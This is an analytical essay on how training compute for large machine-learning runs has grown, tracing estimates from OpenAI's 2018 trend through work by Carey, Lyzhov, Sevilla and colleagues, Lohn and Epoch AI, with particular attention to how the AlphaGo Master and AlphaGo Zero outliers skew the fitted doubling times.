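Carey started with the cost of AlphaGo Zero, which he put at about $10 million including preliminary runs. At Google's public price of $6.50 an hour per TPU, the final run alone would have cost $35 million. He assumed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of its public prices, which brought the estimate down to around $3 million. At the public price, $35 million pays for about 5,600 chips running for 40 days, which matches the 1,400 four-chip machines that AlphaGo Zero's thinking time suggests.

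Starting from $10 million, Carey calculated how long different budgets could sustain the trend. Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and a single experiment would cost that much after roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain the trend for 5 to 6 years if it spent $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share as at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 or 4 years. The trend therefore had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, and Carey stressed that these were upper bounds.

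Carey quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who told a House committee that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five years on existing types of hardware. Carey called this "a bold prediction" because he estimated that private companies would drop out before then.

He also thought the trend could still matter with so little time left, because after another 3.5 years it would reach about 13 million petaflop/s-days. The median of the estimates he used for simulating a human brain over 18 years of life was 7 million. If an AI system could learn as efficiently as a person, that much compute might be enough for human-level ability. But estimates of how much computation a brain performs differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, so the compute required could also be far more than the trend would reach.

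Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018) that the trend could equally mean that very capable systems would arrive later, although people generally took it as a sign that they would arrive sooner. The achievements of 2012 to 2018 were already known, so if they had taken much more compute than people thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. And if progress depended on growth in compute that could not last, it would probably slow down soon.

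Garfinkel regarded this as the default reading because people draw the same conclusion in other fields. When pharmaceutical companies spend exponentially more on research but keep discovering new drugs at the same rate, observers worry about the future of drug discovery. He allowed an exception if some known amount of compute were nearly sufficient for human-level AI, because faster growth would then mean reaching that amount sooner, whatever the returns had been so far. He doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

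*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, accepted part of this. It treats capability as the product of compute and the quality of algorithms, so if capability is fixed and compute turns out to be higher than expected, the estimate of algorithm quality has to come down. But nobody can measure capability precisely, so the higher compute figure could partly mean that existing systems were more capable than people had realised. The author also expected compute to pass plausible estimates of the brain's requirements before the trend ended.

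All three took OpenAI's growth rate as given. If AlphaGo Zero made growth look faster than it was, Carey's deadlines come somewhat later and Garfinkel's revision of the returns to compute shrinks. Only *On AI and Compute* noted that the trend might already have stopped. It had no data on later systems, used AlphaGo Zero as the latest point, and assumed for the sake of argument that growth had continued.

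### Lyzhov's check in 2021

Alex Lyzhov's 2021 LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added his own estimates for recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart. Sevilla and colleagues count seven additional models. The largest was GPT-3, from May 2020, which used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

The comments under the post contain most of his calculations:

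| System | What it does | Lyzhov's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Plays StarCraft II | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Meena | Chatbot | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| iGPT-XL | Generates images | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| GShard, dense version | Translates | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| BigGAN | Generates images | 3 × 10^21 |
| AlphaFold | Predicts protein structures | 1 × 10^20 |

The ratio of 1.5 depends on the figure for AlphaGo Zero, which Lyzhov seems to have read as about 2 × 10^23. With Carey's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the ratio would be 1.9, and with the full count from DeepMind's paper, GPT-3 would not have used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. With any of these figures, growth was far below OpenAI's trend. Lyzhov counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years.

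Lyzhov wrote that returning to the trend line would require an experiment about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The shortfall is larger if the trend is extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero itself. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from then on, it would have reached 9.7 million petaflop/s-days by April 2021, more than 2,500 times the compute used for GPT-3. Lyzhov presumably read his figure from the fitted line, which passes well below AlphaGo Zero. The line through the 12 systems reaches about 300 times GPT-3 by that date.

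### The dispute over AlphaStar

AlphaStar was the system most likely to rescue the trend. A commenter called Bucky pointed out that an earlier calculation on LessWrong had put it at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly where the trend predicted. The two estimates differ in every input except the speed of the chips:

| | Earlier estimate | Lyzhov |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 600 | 12 |
| Days | 14 | 44 |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |
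| Share of peak speed | 50% | 33% |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

The earlier estimate relied on a sentence in DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, which bit-tech quotes: "The AlphaStar league was run for 14 days, using 16 TPUs for each agent". The league was a population of agents that played against one another, and a graph in the announcement showed about 600 of them. If all 600 had trained on their own 16 TPUs for most of the 14 days, the total compute would have been very large.

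Lyzhov thought this misread the announcement. DeepMind kept adding new competitors by branching from existing ones, and the new ones were far stronger. The older ones had apparently stopped learning and remained as fixed opponents, so the 600 were mostly snapshots from during training. He took his own inputs from the paper DeepMind published in *Nature* later in 2019, which is much better evidence than the announcement's ambiguous sentence. The paper describes a larger experiment with three main agents and nine others that trained to find weaknesses.

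Robi Rahman later also objected that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which carry several chips each, and had used a board's speed for each TPU. Rahman put the total at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A news report in The Register (2019) supports Lyzhov, because it counted eight cores in each of the 384 units, or 3,072 in all, and eight cores make a full board. But the same count casts doubt on his figure for Meena, for which he assumed four cores per board. With eight, Meena would come to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

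Either correction would put AlphaStar below OpenAI's trend. Rahman's figure would place it well below AlphaGo Zero, and Lyzhov's would place it at about the same level as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaStar stays on the trend only if it used 600 simultaneous learners, and the *Nature* paper makes that reading very hard to defend.

### A real slowdown or a high starting point

There are two ways to explain why the largest runs stopped growing after 2017. Developers may have become less willing or less able to scale up. Or AlphaGo Zero may have used so much compute for its time that, even with steady growth, other runs took several years to match it.

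Several people offered reasons for a real slowdown. According to Lyzhov, the writer Gwern Branwen blamed disruptions to supply and demand, which could be temporary. Another commenter argued that research money is finite and that a model costing millions of dollars has to earn the money back or answer a question worth the expense. Sevilla and colleagues report that Lohn and Musser still used the 3.4-month doubling time in 2022 but thought that costs, chip supply and engineering difficulties might already have slowed growth.

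Carey's budget limits cannot explain the stall. Lyzhov put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million to $12 million, about the same as Carey's $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Spending therefore stopped growing at less than a thousandth of the $20 billion that Carey thought a large company could afford. Technology companies could have paid for a much larger run in 2019 but apparently saw no sufficient reason to do so.

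The argument for a high starting point is that few other projects could use compute the way AlphaGo Zero did, or needed to. Go has exact rules, so a program can generate as many games as its developers are willing to pay for. Later systems also matched AlphaGo Zero's strength with less compute. OpenAI estimated in a later efficiency study that AlphaZero needed only an eighth as much. DeepMind also would have had little reason to do a larger Go run once it had a program far stronger than any human player.

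The two explanations can both be partly true. Removing AlphaGo Zero and comparing the record runs before and after it roughly separates them. The table uses OpenAI's figures for the earlier systems and 3 × 10^23 FLOP (3,500 petaflop/s-days) for GPT-3.

| From | To | Months | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | 61 | 320,000x | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | 31 | 1.9x | 34 months |
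| AlexNet | GNMT | 48 | 14,000x | 3.5 months |
| GNMT | GPT-3 | 44 | 44x | 8 months |

Growth almost stops when AlphaGo Zero is used as the turning point. Without it, growth slows markedly but continues at about 2.8x a year, as the doubling time lengthens from 3.5 to 8 months. The near-standstill was therefore mostly an effect of measuring from AlphaGo Zero. The remaining slowdown persists despite the uncertainty about GNMT's compute. If GNMT used 25 petaflop/s-days, the doubling time lengthens from 4.0 to 6.2 months, and if it used 250, from 3.1 to 11.6 months.

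Lyzhov's data showed that no published run he knew of had stayed on OpenAI's trend, but not how much growth had slowed. The compute record could have barely moved for three years either because developers had lost interest in scaling or because AlphaGo Zero was far ahead of other runs. In the first case, the compute used in ordinary training runs should also have stopped growing, while in the second it should have kept growing at its old pace. Lyzhov had selected a handful of "large and ambitious" experiments, too few to show the trend among ordinary runs. A year later, Sevilla and colleagues had many more models to work with and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022.

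## The 2022 study that gave large runs a trend of their own

Lyzhov showed that the largest runs had fallen behind OpenAI's line, but he had too few systems to explain why. Sevilla and colleagues compiled data on 123 machine-learning systems from 1952 to early 2022 and proposed that the change came from companies spending far more on a few flagship projects, starting in late 2015. They argued that these projects formed a separate trend, with far more training compute than ordinary research models but slower growth. DeepMind's Go programs are the earliest members of this group, so its apparent growth rate depends a good deal on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

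### The dataset and the three eras

To enter the dataset, a system had to involve learning, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance: more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, a major improvement on earlier results, or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had had little time to collect citations, so the study selected those by judgement. It counted only the final training run of each system, because developers often don't report the compute used in earlier attempts.

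"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" fitted log-linear trends and took 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. It also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2 to allow for errors. That margin is reasonable for a system whose developers describe its training in detail, but far too narrow for AlphaGo Master, whose total compute was a guess.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" excluded five systems before fitting trends because their compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for their time. Many of these came from new fields such as poker or hide-and-seek. The paper kept unusually large runs in order to study them.

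| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5x a year |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3x a year |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3x a year |

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" calls these periods the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. Growth before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law. Whether the Deep Learning Era starts in 2010 or with AlexNet in 2012 makes almost no difference to its doubling time, which is 5.6 months in one case and 5.7 in the other.

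The interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months is probably a mistake. In the same row of the paper's table, the fitted line ends at 2 × 10^18 FLOP, about where a fit that stopped in 2016 would end. A more detailed table, also with 72 regular-scale systems, covers 2012 to 2022 and lists an endpoint of 2 × 10^22 FLOP and an interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months.

In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Twelve years of doubling every 5.7 months would give a factor of only 40 million. The larger number presumably comes from comparing a small run from 2010 with one of the largest from 2021, so it includes the difference in size between ordinary and flagship projects.

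### How a run qualified as large-scale

The authors compared the logarithm of each system's compute with those of systems published within two years of it:

Z = (log C − mean of nearby log C) / standard deviation of nearby log C

From about 2016 onwards, a system with a Z of at least 0.76 counted as large-scale. The researchers first judged from the chart which systems belonged to the upper trend, then chose a threshold that reproduced that judgment, rather than deriving one from a theory of what makes a project large.

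A commenter called StellaAthena objected to this when Jaime Sevilla and colleagues presented the paper on LessWrong. She thought they seemed to have relabelled a few of the most expensive models each year. Sevilla replied that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience", and gave the threshold as 0.72 instead of 0.76. He also named 13 systems that could reasonably fall on either side of the line, including OpenAI Five, Turing NLG and DALL-E. That is a lot for a group that has 16 members in one of the paper's tables and 19 in others. With 19 members, the doubling time rises from 9.9 to 10.7 months, and the upper end of its interval rises from 17 to 26 months.

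A threshold of 0.76 is low enough to produce an upper group even if all the systems belong to one population. If the logarithms of compute followed a single bell curve, about 22% of systems would exceed the threshold. In the paper's regressions for 2016 to 2022, the large-scale group contains 19 of 79 systems, or 24%.

The gap between the groups is not much better as evidence. A line through all 79 systems accounts for only a third of the variance, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 orders of magnitude around it. Cutting a single bell curve of that width at 0.76 would leave an upper group with about 200 times the compute of the lower one, which is also about the gap between the paper's two fitted lines halfway through the period. This is a rough calculation, and there may still have been two kinds of project. An empty band between the groups would be better evidence, but the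 13 doubtful cases suggest there wasn't one.

Sevilla and his co-authors later tried other thresholds and got similar trends. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, which answers part of StellaAthena's objection. But these tests can't show whether Master and Zero distort the upper trend, because both lie so high that they would pass any plausible threshold.

### Why 5.7 months and not 3.4

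OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months came from 15 systems, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. Sevilla and colleagues had more systems, four more years of data and a separate category for large runs. Any of these differences could explain why they got a doubling time of 5.7 months. To find out, they split their data at AlphaZero. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets.

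| Systems | 2012 to AlphaZero | AlphaZero to early 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) |
| Large-scale (from 2015) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

The larger sample explains very little of the difference from OpenAI's result, since 31 systems from the years OpenAI's chart covers give a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure.

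The 2022 study concludes that either the longer period or the separation of large runs is enough to explain the rest. Its central estimates suggest that the longer period matters more. Removing the large-scale systems from the data before AlphaZero lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, lowering growth from 9.5x to 6.3x a year. Extending the data to 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, or 4.3x growth a year, whether or not the large runs are included. However, the intervals are wide enough that 4.5 and 5.7 months could describe the same trend.

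In every row of the table, growth over the whole period is slower than in either part, because the two parts have separate lines that do not meet. For all systems, the earlier line reaches 10^21 FLOP by December 2017, while the later one starts 20 times lower, at 5 × 10^19 FLOP. For large-scale systems, the drop is about 30 times, from 3 × 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP. A single line through the whole period can't jump down in the middle, so it has to be flatter than both parts.

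*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* describes the single-trend reading as a slowdown, with compute doubling every 4 months at first and every 5 months later. This description omits a drop in level between the two trend lines, which explains most of the difference between those rates and the slower 5.7-month doubling time reported for the whole period. Very large runs in 2016 and 2017 contributed to the drop by tilting the earlier line upwards, but they can't be the whole cause because the regular-scale systems show the same pattern without them.

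On LessWrong, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that readers should probably double the timelines of any analysis that relied on OpenAI's rate. If a forecast depends on a fixed number of doublings, its timeline grows by a factor of 5.7 / 3.4, or about 1.7.

### Two trends, or two early high points

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" considers two readings of its data. Either there was a single trend that slowed after 2017, or flagship projects split off from the main trend in late 2015 and OpenAI's trend line was steep because it mixed the two groups. The paper favors the second reading.

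The 2022 study argued that a separate trend for large-scale runs predicted developments after 2017 better, since Lyzhov had shown that OpenAI's single trend did not continue. But the study fitted the large-scale trend to data that ran to early 2022, so the trend described those developments after the fact. A single trend with a drop at the end of 2017 would describe them too.

Sevilla and colleagues also justified the separate trend by arguing that from 2016 some companies were willing to spend far more than earlier trends would have predicted. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The explanation is plausible, since publicity might have justified the cost of the Go and StarCraft projects, and OpenAI could earn money from GPT-3. However, the researchers acknowledged that without inside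 knowledge they could not tell whether such projects were a separate category or the continuation of a trend.

The same estimates suggest that AlphaGo Zero was unusual among flagship projects. GPT-3 used about as much compute three years later but cost roughly an eighth as much, $4.6 million compared with $35 million. The comparison is loose because computing had become cheaper and the estimates come from different people. Still, the spending on AlphaGo Zero looks more like an exceptional effort on Go than part of a lasting rise in budgets.

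If Master and Zero were exceptional, they could explain why the large-scale trend looked slow. The large-scale series runs from September 2015 to early 2022, and its midpoint is in late 2018, more than a year after Zero. Both models therefore fall in the first half of the series, where their very high compute makes the fitted trend line flatter.

The paper's fitted lines also could not have kept their slopes for long. In 2016 the large-scale line was about 1,300 times as high as the regular-scale line. By 2022 the ratio had fallen to 30, and at that pace the lines would have met around 2027. Because the upper group consists of runs that are unusually large for their time, either compute growth in the largest runs had to speed up or growth in ordinary runs had to slow down.

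"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" puts little weight on the slower pace and says it might be noise. It lists possible causes if the slowdown is real, such as the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a huge model across many processors, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. The chip shortage came too late to explain why no run in 2018 or 2019 overtook AlphaGo Zero.

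Another result in the paper counts against fitting any trend through the Go systems. When the data were split by field, compute doubled every 6.0 months in computer vision and every 4.8 months in language, both with fairly narrow intervals. For the 13 game-playing systems, the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval ran from −4.1 to 35.5. A negative doubling time means that compute was shrinking, so the data could not establish that compute for games was growing. The paper suggests that different games might follow different scaling laws, or that researchers may not have advanced as steadily in games as in other fields. In either case, the compute used to train a Go program would be a poor basis for predicting how much the next language model will use.

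### Records with and without the two systems

An appendix to the paper tests the effect of Master and Zero directly, using only record-setting runs. The paper warns that outliers are likely to dominate such a series but still calls it informative.

| Records | Number | Slope, orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 10 | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) | 19.9 months (14.4–30.4) | 0.83 |
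| 2009–2016 | 7 | 0.4 (0.3–1.2) | 7.2 months (3.1–11.9) | 0.81 |
| 2016–2022, with Master and Zero | 7 | 0.4 (0.3–1.6) | 8.5 months (2.3–19.3) | 0.66 |
| 2016–2022, without them | 9 | 0.5 (0.3–0.6) | 7.5 months (from 6.1) | 0.93 |

R² is the share of variance that the line accounts for. The paper prints 7.1 months as the upper end of the last interval, which must be an error because the median is 7.6. The lower end of the slope interval, 0.3, corresponds to a doubling time of about 12 months. The appendix text also gives a doubling time of one year with the two systems included, but the table has 8.5 months, which agrees with the start and end values of the fitted line.

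Leaving out the two systems raises estimated growth only from about 2.7x to 3.0x a year. It affects the uncertainty far more, lowering the upper end of the slope interval from 1.6 (40x a year) to 0.6 (4x a year).

The bootstrap produces such extreme slopes because the series with Master and Zero has only two records after 2017, both from the second half of 2021. Each bootstrap sample draws seven runs with replacement from the seven in the series, and about 9% of samples miss both late ones. The line is then fitted only to the steep climb from the first AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. One author had met a similar problem when extrapolating records in quantum computing, and had used the bootstrap there too, to keep a single outlier from dominating the result. Here the bootstrap shows how unstable the slope is, but the central estimate still depends on the same few runs.

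Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, record training compute doubled at nearly the same pace after 2016 as before, every 7.5 months compared with 7.2. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" concludes that its main findings hold up. That is fair for the jump in late 2015, which is still visible on the paper's chart of records without the two systems. It is less justified for the large-scale trend, in which compute doubles only every 10 months. The evidence that companies moved to a higher level of compute around 2015 is therefore better than the evidence that growth was slower afterwards.

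### How one record hides the next

Removing two systems increased the number of records from seven to nine. A very large run adds one high point to a series of records, but it also keeps out every later run that doesn't exceed it.

Without Master and Zero, the record-setting runs from late 2015 onwards are AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee, GNMT, AlphaZero, Megatron-BERT, AlphaStar, GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and Megatron-Turing NLG 530B. Including them removes AlphaZero, Megatron-BERT, AlphaStar and GPT-3 from the list. By the study's figures, AlphaGo Zero held the record from October 2017 until August 2021, when AI21 Labs released the language model Jurassic-1-Jumbo. A forecaster who tracked only records would have seen no growth for 46 months, although runs below the record were growing throughout.

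How long a record lasts depends on how far it lies above the trend. If other records double every T months, a run that is k times above their trend stays unbeaten for about

T × log2(k) months

With a doubling time of 7.5 months, a run 22 times above the trend would hold the record for 33 months, and one 50 times above it for 42 months.

To test how much a record affects the trend, an analyst therefore has to remove it and rebuild the list of records. Deleting Master and Zero from the seven records and refitting the other five would leave a gap of almost five years between GNMT and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, even though four other runs in the dataset become records in that period once Master and Zero are removed.

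Small errors in a compute estimate can also matter more for records than for an ordinary regression. GPT-3 missed the record by only about 10%. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what Sevilla and his co-authors assumed. Using OpenAI's estimate would also lower the figure for AlphaGo Master, since analysts scaled it from Zero's. AlphaStar, at 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP by Lyzhov's count, would have set a record in October 2019, and GPT-3 another in May 2020. The apparent standstill would have lasted 24 months instead of 46.

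Epoch AI's revised figures put both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero below GNMT, which removes the standstill. The list without those two systems also changes, because AlphaZero, at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP in Epoch AI's *Training cluster size*, is no longer close to a record.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The authors also posted their comparison with OpenAI on LessWrong, where a commenter thought that the AlphaGo systems played a huge role in the large-scale trend. In the authors' spreadsheet, Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and Zero used about twice as much as Master later that year. Epoch AI's older figures put Master's lead at 30 times, so the spreadsheet must have had slightly different figures. By late 2021, five systems, all language models, had used more compute than Zero, and the largest had used four times as much.

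The commenter then pointed out that the two systems made the trend look steeper in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, when they were near the end of the series. By 2022 they were in the first half of the large-scale era and made it look shallower. The commenter considered them off-trend even compared with other large-scale systems, because DeepMind had been more willing to spend compute on AlphaGo than anyone had been on any other model.

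The author who replied was "personally sympathetic" to treating both systems as off-trend. He said that including them in the regression on all large-scale systems did not change the median slope but made the result much noisier. He referred to the appendix on records for a similar effect.

The slope may appear unchanged partly because of rounding. The paper gives slopes to one decimal place, and a reported slope of 0.4 can mean a doubling time from 8.0 to 10.3 months. For a group of fewer than 20 systems, the formula for adding a run to a fit suggests the pair should have flattened the line at least a little.

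Even so, the 2022 paper kept Master and Zero in its main large-scale regression and left them out only in the appendix. Epoch AI's 2024 *Training compute of frontier AI models* returned to the question with three times as much data and selected the largest models by rank instead of by Z-score.

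## The 2023 and 2024 analyses of a slowdown around 2018

Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the largest training runs had grown by only 2.3x a year since late 2015, but thought the slower pace might be noise. Using more data from the same database, Andrew Lohn in 2023 and Epoch AI in 2024 both concluded that growth in the largest runs had slowed. Epoch AI put recent growth at about 4x a year. Both results depend on which runs count as the frontier. Epoch AI's growth rate also depends on how it treats AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but the effect is more complicated than its summary suggests.

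### How Lohn tested for a slowdown

In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) selected models that used "at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder", then compared a straight log-linear fit with a kinked one.

A kinked line can always get at least as close to the data as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. A fair comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) does this. For a least-squares fit it is, apart from a constant,

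BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

where n is the number of runs, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared vertical distances from the line. Lower is better. With 100 runs, each extra parameter adds 4.6 points, so it has to reduce the RSS by about 4.5% to be worth including. If two fits were equally plausible beforehand, a BIC difference of Δ means odds of roughly e^(Δ/2) in favour of the lower one.

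Lohn treats a difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong. The kinked line scored 32 points better than the straight one. He also used the Akaike Information Criterion, which adds 2 points per parameter whatever the sample size, and put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million. If the kink adds two parameters (a second slope and a break date), the two results imply a sample of about 40 runs.

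Those odds are less decisive than they look, because both criteria assume that runs scatter independently around the line, with few extreme values. Lohn's selection rule removes runs far below the record, which distorts the scatter. Both criteria also use squared distances from the line, so a single very large run can greatly strengthen the apparent case for a kink.

Lohn offered OpenAI's GPT models as a second sign of slowing. GPT-2 followed GPT-1 after about 250 days, GPT-3 took another 500 days and GPT-4 another 1,000. But by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-1 used only about 1/500 as much compute as an image classifier released a month earlier, so OpenAI was catching up with the largest runs. Compute grew at about 700x a year from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 50x a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 4.4x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The last rate is close to that of the frontier as a whole, so the longer gaps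 are weak evidence that the frontier slowed.

### How one record changes the sample

Epoch AI objected that Lohn's definition of the frontier is more sensitive to outliers than its own. It also misdescribed his rule as selecting models "within 10%" of the previous record, when the rule actually admits runs up to ten times smaller than the record. Read literally, "within 10%" would require at least 90% of the record, and the first run to qualify after AlphaGo Zero would be GPT-3 in May 2020, by a very small margin.

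The objection still holds for Lohn's actual rule. He took his data from Epoch AI in November 2023, and in April 2024 Rahman and colleagues still described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as exceeding 10^23 FLOP, so his rule would have admitted both. AlphaGo Zero then affects the fit twice, as a very high point in 2017 and as the record to which later runs are compared.

Epoch AI's preferred rule selects models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. The table shows how much compute a new run needed to qualify under each rule at the end of October 2017. It uses the older figures for the two Go systems and Epoch AI's current estimates for all others.

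| Rule | Without the Go systems (FLOP) | With them (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the record | 6.6 × 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 52x |
| Among the ten largest | 1.0 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 4x |

With the Go systems included, the next run after AlphaGo Zero to meet Lohn's rule is AlphaStar, two years later at the end of October 2019. Without them, nine runs qualify in the same period. Eight are language models, including GPT-2, RoBERTa, Megatron-BERT and T5-11B, and the ninth is the image classifier released a month before GPT-1. T5-11B, at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is only a few percent below the higher threshold that applies when the Go systems are included. Excluding these nine runs removes the lower part of the data for 2018 and 2019, which makes later growth look slower, in addition to the direct effect of the two high points.

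The Go systems affect the top-ten rule much less. Over the same two years, they displace only two or three runs, all below 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Their exact size also makes no difference to which other runs are selected. If Zero had used a hundred times as much compute, it would still have taken one place in the top ten, whereas Lohn's threshold would have risen a hundredfold.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to select by rank. A rule based on quantiles or on distance from the overall trend depends on which smaller models happen to be in the database. If researchers add a hundred small academic models, the average falls and the set of "unusually large" runs changes, but the top ten stays the same. This mattered for Epoch AI, which had 98 compute estimates for models since 2010 in its 2022 study and 333 by May 2024.

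### The four models of growth

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis fitted four curves to the frontier models released between 2010 and May 2024:

- A simple exponential, which is a single straight line on a log scale.
- A kinked fit, which Epoch AI calls a "discrete acceleration" even when growth slows.
- A discontinuous fit, which allows a jump in level as well as a change of slope.
- A hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

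For the kinked and discontinuous fits, Epoch AI chose the break date with the lowest BIC and required at least ten models on each side. It then drew 1,000 bootstrap samples to get intervals for the slopes and break dates, and to count how often each curve had a lower BIC than the simple exponential.

The analysis also used ten-fold cross-validation. This divides the data into ten groups, fits the curve to nine of them and measures its error on the tenth, repeating until each group has been left out once. A curve that only follows quirks of the sample should do poorly on models it was not fitted to.

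Hyperbolic growth fit the frontier models poorly. Its BIC was 37 points worse than the simple exponential's with the Go systems in the data and 39 points worse without them, and it did not have the lower BIC in any bootstrap sample. That left the simple exponential and the two fits with a break as the plausible candidates.

### Results with and without the two Go systems

Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its main estimate of recent frontier growth. It called them "non-central examples of modern machine learning" and said that "most of their training compute was used in game simulations to generate data". It also objected that including them in the fit made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

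The first two reasons would apply to other systems that Epoch AI kept. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were also game-playing programs that generated their own training data through simulation. The two Go systems differed from these mainly in their influence on the trend.

The table gives annual growth over the whole period for the simple fit and after the break for the other two. Epoch AI labels the bracketed intervals as 90% in its tables but describes them as 80% in the text of its appendix.

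| Fit | With both Go systems | Break | Without them | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5.26x (4.86–5.69) | – | 5.30x (4.90–5.73) | – |
| Kinked | 3.33x (2.78–4.12) | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016–Jan 2018) | 4.17x (3.58–4.86) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016–Aug 2019) |
| Discontinuous | 4.35x (3.71–5.34) | June 2018 (Dec 2016–Apr 2019) | 4.82x (3.80–5.99) | Aug 2018 (Sept 2014–June 2020) |

Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero barely changes the slope of the single-trend fit. It changes the slope of the kinked fit most, shortening the doubling time after the break from 6.9 to 5.8 months. The constructed example with an outlier at the break date shows the same pattern.

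In the discontinuous fit, the line can restart at a lower level after the Go systems. Both systems fall before the break, so they can change the slope after it only by moving the break date or by keeping other runs out of the top ten. The estimate of that slope still moves from 4.35x to 4.82x, but each figure lies well within the other's interval.

Removing the two systems also makes the break dates less certain. The interval for the kink widens from about 13 months to almost three years, and the interval for the discontinuous break then covers nearly six years. Much of the apparent precision of "around 2018" therefore comes from the two systems, which Epoch AI dates to October 2017.

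### Which comparison the summary makes

Epoch AI's main text reports growth of 4.2x a year without the Go systems and 3.3x a year with them, and describes the second figure as the best fit when they are included. But in the appendix, the discontinuous fit has a lower BIC in that case, and a footnote to the same article confirms that this fit is preferred. The best fit with the two systems therefore has recent growth of 4.35x a year, not 3.3x.

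This table gives each fit's BIC relative to the simple exponential, where negative numbers are better, and its mean squared error in cross-validation.

| Fit | BIC with both | Error with both | BIC without | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Kinked | −37.9 | 0.63 | −20.9 | 0.51 |
| Discontinuous | −44.2 | 0.60 | −19.2 | 0.54 |

If an analyst chooses the fit with the lowest BIC in each case, estimated recent growth is 4.35x a year with the Go systems and slightly lower, at 4.17x, without them. The contrast between 3.3x and 4.2x appears only if the analyst uses a kinked fit in both cases.

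It is reasonable to change only the data and keep everything else the same, because this isolates the effect of the two Go systems. Including them lowers estimated recent growth from 4.17x to 3.33x in the kinked fit and from 4.82x to 4.35x in the discontinuous one. But this comparison measures their influence on a chosen curve, so 3.3x isn't necessarily the best estimate for someone who includes them.

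With the two systems included, the discontinuous fit has a better BIC than the kinked fit by 6.3 points, which is strong evidence on Lohn's scale. With them excluded, the kinked fit is better by only 1.7 points, which he would call insignificant. Without the outliers, the data therefore give little reason to choose 4.17x over 4.82x.

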